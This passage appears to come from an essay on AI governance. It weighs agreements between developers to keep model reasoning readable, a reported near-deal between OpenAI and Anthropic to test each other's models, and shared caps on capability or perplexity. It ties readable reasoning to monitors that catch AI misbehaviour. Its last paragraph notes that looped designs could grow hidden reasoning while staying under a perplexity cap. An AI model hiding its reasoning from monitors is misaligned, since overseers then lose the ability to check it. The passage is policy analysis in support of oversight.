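An agreement between developers could, in principle, end the prisoner's dilemma. In the invented example, both firms would gain $10 million a year by agreeing to keep their designs readable, but either could gain $30 million by breaking the agreement while the other kept it. The agreement would hold only if each firm could detect cheating and the penalty for it exceeded $30 million.

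Developers have struggled to cooperate even when they would not have to give up any performance. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal fell apart after reaching the contracts stage.

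Pachocki has proposed shared limits tied to measured progress in the models. Developers could check a number more easily than a promise to keep models understandable. OpenAI has since released data on its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz calls "an excellent sign". Other developers would need to publish comparable figures, measured on the same text, before anyone could set a limit.

Whether such a limit would reward readability depends on what it measures. A cap on general capability would slow the growth of unwritten reasoning and so keep models readable for longer, but it would not favour a readable model over an equally capable opaque one. A limit that was higher for developers whose monitors still caught misbehaviour would give them a reason to protect readability. A cap on perplexity alone could do harm, because looped designs may improve unwritten reasoning by more than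 their perplexity suggests. A developer that had reached the cap could add loops and get a more capable model while staying within the limit.
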